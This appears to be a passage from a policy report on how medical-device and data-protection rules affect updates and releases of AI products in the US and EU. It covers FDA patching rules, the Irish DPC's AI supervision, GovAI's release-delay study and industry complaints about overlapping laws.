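### Do regulators forbid quick security patches?

The FDA states in its fact sheet on cybersecurity that manufacturers can always update a medical device for security, and that the agency does not typically need to review changes made solely for that purpose. Hospitals and manufacturers sometimes say that a device cannot have a security patch because the regulator approved it in its existing form, but in the United States this is mostly untrue.

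A statute that has applied to new submissions since March 2023 requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to plan how they will deal with security flaws after sale. They must also provide regular updates and patch, as soon as possible, critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks. FDA guidance from 2016 also encourages manufacturers to act quickly. The agency does not intend to enforce certain reporting duties for a serious flaw if the manufacturer tells customers within 30 days, distributes a fix within 60, and takes part in an information-sharing group, and if nobody has died or suffered serious harm.

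The word "solely" matters for AI because a patch may replace a component that decodes images, and a tiny difference in the decoded pixels can move a borderline scan across the cut-off. The manufacturer can check for this by running several thousand stored scans through both versions. If every score is identical, the patch probably has not changed how the tool reads scans. If some scores differ, the manufacturer has to find out whether the differences matter medically. This takes longer, but the patch may still not require a new submission.

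EU law also expects manufacturers to deal with security problems throughout a device's life. MDCG's 2025 guidance requires them to detect and respond to incidents and to protect AI-specific assets such as the trained model.

Slow patching has harmed patient care. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health trusts in England. Microsoft had released a fix for supported versions of Windows two months earlier. The UK's National Audit Office reported that the attack affected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 per cent of the total. Hospitals could not update some equipment, such as MRI scanners, because the suppliers controlled the software and often provided poor support. These problems lay with hospitals' IT management and their suppliers, and the auditors did not attribute them to device approval.

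WannaCry is evidence about hospital equipment in general, and nobody appears to have measured how much approval rules delay patches for medical AI. Almarie and colleagues found that only 54 per cent of the 2024 device summaries mentioned cybersecurity, but that figure doesn't measure how quickly companies fix flaws.

### How an update can cause harm

Regulators review updated medical AI again because a new version may be worse than the old one. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes the concern that an algorithm that keeps learning could come to differ from the version the FDA examined. It may get worse for some patients while its average accuracy improves.

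Wu and colleagues found an example of this in *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), using models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. When they tried the models at new hospitals, the AUC fell by as much as 0.18. Retraining on local images recovered up to 0.23, but the retrained models performed significantly worse at the original hospital. Sending such an update to every customer would help the new hospitals but harm patients at the old one. The result comes from a single type of model, but it is a good reason to test updates at every kind of site where hospitals use the tool.

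Security updates carry risks too. In 2017 the FDA approved one for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States. Based on earlier updates, Abbott expected 0.003 per cent of devices to lose all function during the update, or about 14 pacemakers if every patient had it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals. Careful testing and a gradual release would have limited the damage without any regulator's involvement.

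### Why manufacturers rarely retrain their models

Wu and colleagues also counted how often manufacturers update AI devices authorised by the FDA. Fewer than 2 per cent of devices reported an update that involved retraining on new data, whereas nearly a quarter reported new functions or marketing claims. The count relies on FDA documents, so it misses changes that manufacturers judged too small to submit. Even so, it suggests that most authorised models remain unchanged.

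Overlapping laws cannot be the main reason for the pattern, because the United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's second test, and that test does not yet apply in the EU. Some manufacturers sell one version worldwide and may be preparing for the EU rules, but the pattern already existed in 2024, so this can hardly explain it.

Cost and weak incentives are a better explanation. Manufacturers do go back to the FDA when a new function will bring in customers. Retraining a model to restore its accuracy costs money for data, testing and perhaps a submission, and hospitals may not notice the difference. Many hospitals cannot easily measure a tool's accuracy, because they would need to know which patients really had the disease. Public documents are little help, since only 29 per cent of the 2024 summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity.

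Legal uncertainty probably matters more in the EU. The European Commission found that national authorities and notified bodies apply the device rules inconsistently, and that assessments are costly and unpredictable. A manufacturer that does not know whether its notified body will count retraining as a substantial change has good reason to postpone it. For devices with certificates under the old directives, the law itself is the obstacle, but only until the transition periods end. It is unknown how many scan readers this obstacle affects.

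Some manufacturers may also lose control over updates. If a scan reader uses another company's AI model, that company can change or withdraw the model for commercial reasons. The amended AI Act requires written agreements between makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, and DLA Piper advises using these agreements to allocate responsibility for model updates. A device manufacturer should secure the right to keep using the tested version until it has validated the next one.

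### Does advance approval keep patients safe?

A good plan keeps the most useful part of renewed review by having someone outside the company decide what a new version must achieve. Fibresolve's fixed targets are a sensible example. Comparing each update only with the previous version would miss a gradual decline. If each update may be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the last, a tool that starts at 92 per cent could fall to 82 per cent after five updates, even though every update passed its test. A fixed minimum prevents this for patients overall, but Fibresolve's check on particular groups compared the new version with the previous one, so repeated updates could still slowly make the tool worse for a small group.

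The tool's accuracy is also hard to measure for small groups. If the test data contains 50 sick patients from one group and the tool finds 45 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90 per cent, with a margin of error of about eight points, so a real drop of five points could easily go unnoticed. The manufacturer can collect more cases from that group or set a higher minimum sensitivity to allow for the uncertainty.

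A pre-approved update plan cannot cover a change that nobody foresaw, such as a new disease that looks like an old one on a scan. The manufacturer then needs a new review, and hospitals need to be told that the tool has become unreliable while that review is still under way. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that draft FDA guidance from 2025 discusses post-sale monitoring of devices to detect shifts in their data. Every plan should include this monitoring, because advance approval saves time only once somebody has noticed that the model needs an update.

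## Evidence across firms, and the dispute over how real the conflicts are

The count of FDA documents showed that most authorised medical models stay unchanged, but not why. Similarly, other studies of many companies record delays, costs and altered products fairly well, but seldom identify which rules clashed or whether anyone became less safe.

### The Irish regulator's review

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead GDPR supervisor for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) reviews its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. A company describes a planned product to the DPC before launch, and the regulator's staff study the company's risk assessments and recommend changes. The DPC calls this process voluntary.

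Companies' engagement with the Data Protection Commission (DPC) is voluntary only in a qualified sense. *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that 498 of the DPC's 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025 concerned multinational technology companies, and that the DPC initiated 57 per cent of them. A company can decline to talk, but the DPC also fined TikTok €530 million that year.

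The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) counts about 180 AI products and services in the five years, from companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. One of its deputy commissioners told Linkomies, the author of *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, that by May 2026 AI accounted for a quarter of the DPC's engagement with companies, and that generative AI made up 79 per cent of that AI engagement. Most of the AI engagements ended in recommendations.

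Two problems recurred. Companies relied on legitimate interests to train models on personal data without always justifying it well, and they did not tell people clearly enough what they were doing. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that 72 per cent of the supervision team's "decisions" involved transparency. She probably means recommendations, because the team works separately from the DPC's formal inquiries.

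Some companies had a safety reason for saying little about their fraud-detection software. The DPC accepts that criminals might evade the software if they learned how it works, or even that it exists. But it told companies that they must still inform people beforehand, even if they explain the software afterwards. Lenders face the same trade-off when they explain a credit decision. A company can ease the trade-off by disclosing that it screens for fraud without publishing the warning signs.

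The DPC's summary of the review does not count the products that companies delayed, altered or dropped. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes some individual cases:

| Product | When the DPC learned of it | Main changes | Start in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn's AI training on members' data | March 2025 | Less data, from a shorter period; filters for sensitive groups; stronger exclusion of under-18s | Planned for November 2025 |
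| Meta's AI training on public posts | Before June 2024, when Meta paused it at the DPC's request | Clearer notices, an easier objection form, de-identification and filters | 2025 |
| Meta's face matching to detect scam adverts | September 2024 | Clearer notices about photos and how long Meta keeps the data | March 2025 |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | February 2025 | Clearer notices, including advice to monitor the agent | July 2025 |
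| Etsy's customer-support chatbot | March 2025 | Clearer information about data and retention | September 2025 |

Only some of the intervals in the table are delays. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in both the United States and Europe in July 2025, so most of the five months before the European launch was ordinary development. Meta's training pause was a delay, because the company stopped at the DPC's request.

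In these accounts, none of the four companies removed a safeguard. OpenAI's new notice may even have made its product slightly safer, because it reminds users to watch software that can act on their behalf. The closest case to a loss of protection is the possible delay to Meta's face-matching tool. Fraudsters use pictures of celebrities to make their adverts look trustworthy, and the tool compares the faces in suspicious adverts with those of public figures who have agreed to take part. If the DPC's questions delayed it, some Europeans may have lost money to scams in the meantime. But the annual report doesn't give the reason for the six-month interval, and it lists changes only to the wording of notices and help pages.

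In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026), the Data Protection Commission reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, but have now promised not to. The DPC considers such training a breach of the GDPR, partly because the people who wrote to an agent's user may not know that the agent exists. No law required the companies to use the messages, so the GDPR limited a commercial plan and did not conflict with another legal duty.

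Two other cases in the annual report do involve competing rules, though neither is about AI. A draft of Ireland's consumer protection code would have required financial firms to keep data on people who asked for a quote but never became customers for six years. After the DPC objected, the final code set the period at 12 months. In the other case, a contract required credit unions to send copies of their suspicious transaction reports to a payment company in Malta. The DPC consulted the Maltese authorities, and the parties removed the requirement. Changing the rule or the contract resolved both conflicts, which suggests that companies should ask for such changes more often.

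All of this is a regulator's account of its own work, which the DPC also entered for an international privacy award (Data Protection Commission, *Global Awards Entry Form 2025*, 2025). The DPC measures success by improved compliance with data protection law, and it had no particular reason to look for safety functions that companies quietly left out. Its staff also could not assess a product that a company never showed them. The DPC stresses that it has not approved LinkedIn's or Meta's training, so both companies still carry the legal risk even though they made the changes.

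### Models that arrived late

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the UK research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language models, including some that a regulator might not see. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released the models between June 2018 and May 2026. About 11 per cent of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7 per cent for the UK. Meta's rates were the highest, at about 26 per cent for the EU and 15 per cent for the UK.

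The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each of the 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main legal barrier, particularly for training on personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a release, although its rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period.

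The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, so if the legal texts had made a release impossible, companies would have held it back in both places. GovAI attributes the difference in releases to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower clarification of how the rules apply to language models. This suggests that legal uncertainty is the main problem.

The change over time does too. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached the EU or the UK late, although the amendment to the AI Act came only in July and the relevant parts of the GDPR had not changed. The improvement could have come from the joint opinion on AI models that European data protection authorities published in December 2024, or from companies having become better at compliance. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater obstacle for Europeans, since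 US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

These figures measure access to models. A late release may spare people a new model's faults, or leave them with an older model that has weaker safeguards. The delay may also matter less than it appears. When Claude 3 Opus was the highest-ranked model, people in the EU waited 71 days for the web version, but European developers could build it into their own products from the first day. A count of releases also does not show whether a model that arrived on time was missing a protective function.

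### Surveys of developers

The figure most relevant to safety comes from an opinion article by the FII Institute (2026), a Saudi-backed foundation. The article cites an unnamed survey of more than 1,000 technology firms, in which nearly 60 per cent of EU and UK developers reported delayed launches and a third had removed features to comply with regulation.

A third is a large share, but the figure doesn't show what the developers removed. A vendor that took emotion recognition out of its hiring tool because the AI Act bans it at work would count, even though that change protects applicants. So would a vendor that stopped logging errors because it feared the GDPR, which makes faults harder to find. The figure also doesn't show whether the developers faced two conflicting rules or were following just one.

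The survey may be the one that Jones (2025) described in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, an article for the news site Semafor. That survey came from The App Association, a trade group that lobbies for lighter regulation and received more than half of its funding from Apple, as Bloomberg reported in 2022. Nearly 60 per cent of small European technology companies said that regulation had delayed their product development, compared with 44 per cent of small American ones. If the American figure is a rough guide to how often small companies anywhere blame regulation, European rules account for only about 16 of the nearly 60 percentage points. Even that comparison relies on companies' own explanations, and managers may prefer to blame a delay on regulation rather than on a failed prototype.

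A better survey would ask engineers which feature they last removed, what it did and which duties led them to remove it. It would also need a sponsor with no stake in the answers.

### What it costs to answer to several agencies

The best statistical evidence concerns American companies in general. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) studied what happens when several federal agencies oversee the same issue. They used the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of proposed rules, final rules and notices. According to their summary of the method, software sorted the texts from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics by finding words that tend to occur together. The researchers then estimated how much each topic mattered to each company.

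As a simplified example of such a measure, suppose two agencies each write half the rules on data security and one agency writes all the rules on food labelling. A common index of fragmentation subtracts the sum of the squared shares from 1, which gives 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5 for data security and 1 − 1² = 0 for labelling. If data security makes up 80 per cent of a company's regulatory concerns and labelling 20 per cent, the company's score is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. In the dataset that accompanies *Regulatory Fragmentation*, a higher score likewise means a company is regulated by more agencies.

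Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that fragmentation raises a company's costs and lowers its productivity, profitability and growth. It also deters new companies from entering an industry and makes small ones more likely to leave. Redundant rules explain part of the effect, but inconsistencies between agencies explain more. This matters for the EU because merging two forms removes redundancy without resolving the inconsistencies.

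The study measures money and growth, not safety. A second agency might cost a company a lot and still protect its customers, for example by noticing a leak of medical records that the product safety inspector isn't trained to find. Later research also looks at financial outcomes. *Spillovers from Regulatory Fragmentation* (2024) links fragmentation to higher effective tax rates, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* reports fewer takeovers, though the stock market reacted better to those that went ahead. Researchers could run the same analysis with product recalls or injuries as the outcome, and the results would be much more useful here.

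### Industry's list of conflicts

In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules. The EU later postponed the high-risk duties, but the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule.

A month earlier, the German digital industry association Bitkom had published a more specific complaint, *From Patchwork to Blueprint* (2025), which lists problems in how the EU's digital laws interact and suggests solutions. Nine entries concern the GDPR and the AI Act. Four of these are mainly about duplicated records, risk assessments, incident reports and security requirements. Two describe legal uncertainty, one about re-using personal data for training and the other about who is responsible when the laws place their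 main duties on different companies. Another concerns the mismatch between the two laws' meanings of "high risk".

Only two of the nine entries describe a conflict or tension between legal requirements, and both concern sensitive data. The first is bias testing, where Bitkom wanted the AI Act's exception to cover systems outside the high-risk list, as Article 4a now does. The second is accuracy. For example, the AI Act will require a tool that detects skin cancer to be appropriately accurate, which probably takes many patients' records, but the GDPR restricts the use of health data. Article 4a helps only with bias, so a company that wants to improve the tool's accuracy for everybody needs another exception, such as explicit consent or scientific research. One will usually be available, so this is a trade-off with some legal uncertainty, though it is still the best unresolved example on the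 list.

Elsewhere Bitkom uses "conflict" more loosely. It describes a "technical conflict" between the GDPR and DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, because DORA allows firms to store pseudonymised data in test systems and data protection law generally would not. But a permission cannot strictly conflict with a ban, because a bank can obey both laws by not using the permission.

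Industry's more persuasive argument, which doesn't depend on strict conflicts, is that a company has one team to satisfy all the rules, so writing a second version of the same report takes time away from testing the product. The staff of the start-up that installed better logs made a similar complaint about governance. Bitkom adds that clauses like Article 2(7), which leave the GDPR unaffected, do not help an engineer decide how much data to keep, and it asks for rules on which law takes precedence. The finding that inconsistency between agencies costs more than redundancy supports this argument, as does the European Parliament's study, which identified the combined burden of the laws as the problem.

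GovAI's results count against part of this argument. Releases in Europe became more punctual as the AI Act's rules for models began to apply, which would be surprising if overlap between the laws were holding AI back there. Companies had trouble mainly with one law, and the trouble faded once they understood it better. The July 2026 amendment, which saves public bodies time on impact assessments, offers another test. If they use that time to check their systems, the argument about wasted hours will look much stronger. If they employ fewer people instead, the overlap was expensive but did not make systems much less safe.

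### Can regulators reconcile the laws?

Data protection authorities generally reply that the laws are compatible if companies plan for both from the start. The Data Protection Commission says its experience with 180 products shows that innovation and strict data protection can coexist. Dale Sunderland, one of its commissioners, has said that companies should not treat the impact assessments under the GDPR and the AI Act as entirely separate exercises (Law Society of Ireland, *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’*). For example, an engineer who identifies the people a hiring tool might harm can use that analysis in both assessments.

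The cases so far mostly support the regulators on the law. An employer can keep a minimal log and still respect the right to erasure, and a lender can explain a refusal without publishing its formula. When a rule did require too much, as with the six-year retention period in Ireland, an early objection was enough to change it.

But sometimes the laws can be read together only after a legislature amends them. Dating apps had no clear way to test for ethnic bias until the legislature adopted Article 4a, and a closer reading of the existing law would not have given them one. The American order to preserve ChatGPT logs is a harder example, because European regulators have no authority over a court in New York. The EDPS implicitly accepts that coherence takes work. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) mentions a debate it organised on how to apply the digital laws consistently across sectors.

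Two kinds of evidence would count strongly against the regulators' view. One is a documented case in which a company brought a safety function to the DPC, answered all its questions and still found no lawful way to offer it. The other is interviews showing that companies drop such functions before contacting a regulator. The DPC could search its own files for the first kind.

### Is conflict a pretext for deregulation?

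Civil society groups suspect that companies call a rule contradictory when they only find it inconvenient. In 2025, 52 organisations and experts signed an open letter opposing attempts to weaken the AI Act in the name of simplification. Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner, has warned that the EU's next reform would be a "land grab" for data. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) reports campaigners' view that the reform puts AI companies' interests above citizens' rights.

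The suspicion has a sound basis, because personal data is valuable for training and a company gains from any exception, whether or not a second law made it necessary. Several large companies went as far as planning to train on private messages. Industry has also often asked for a delay or broader permission when a clearer explanation would have solved the problem it described. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that many European policymakers believe technology companies have postponed launches to make a political point. The companies say they were being prudent.

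GovAI's data fits both explanations. Meta delayed a far larger share of its releases than the four companies did on average, though all of them faced the same laws. It may have exaggerated the difficulty of complying, or it may have had more to fear because it wanted to train on its own users' posts and photographs. Internal emails or minutes about particular launches could distinguish the two, but companies rarely publish them.

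Complaints about conflict are not always a pretext, since some come from people with nothing to gain. Thorn, the child-protection charity, would test image models more if the criminal law were clearer. The European data protection authorities, which are not allies of the technology industry, supported extending the exception for bias testing that Bitkom had asked for. The best test of the other complaints is what companies do with an exception once they have it. If few of them use Article 4a to look for bias, campaigners will have reason to question why they wanted it.

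### The pending reform and the joint guidelines

The reform Schrems opposes is the wider part of the Digital Omnibus, which covers data, privacy and cybersecurity. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 alongside the changes to the AI Act. In July 2026 DLA Piper noted that it was still going through the legislative process separately from those changes, and it remained a proposal in September.

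The Commission's proposal combines measures that should be judged separately. A single portal for incident reports under several laws would remove duplication, with no obvious harm to anyone. The Commission also proposed to confirm in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. This would reduce the uncertainty that GovAI found behind many delays, but how well it protects people would depend on the conditions attached. A third change would narrow the definition of personal data. This would end some conflicts by removing some data from the GDPR's scope, but people would lose their GDPR right to have that data corrected or erased.

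The EDPB and the EDPS made a similar distinction in their joint opinion of February 2026. According to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*, they supported simplification but had significant concerns that the proposal would narrow data protection and might create new legal uncertainty. If the definition of personal data changed, companies would have to reconsider which of their existing records it covers.

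The planned joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR, still in preparation in June 2026, could settle more of the practical disputes, including those over erasing log entries and using outside auditors for bias tests, without changing either law. Courts would not have to follow the guidelines, but a company that did could expect fairly little trouble from the authorities that wrote them.

Bitkom made almost the same request in 2025, when it called for joint guidance that works through typical conflicts and gives a solution for each. If the guidelines include such examples, companies will find it harder to blame the law for incomplete logs or untested models. If they only restate that both laws apply, engineers will still have to decide themselves how much of one protection to give up for another.
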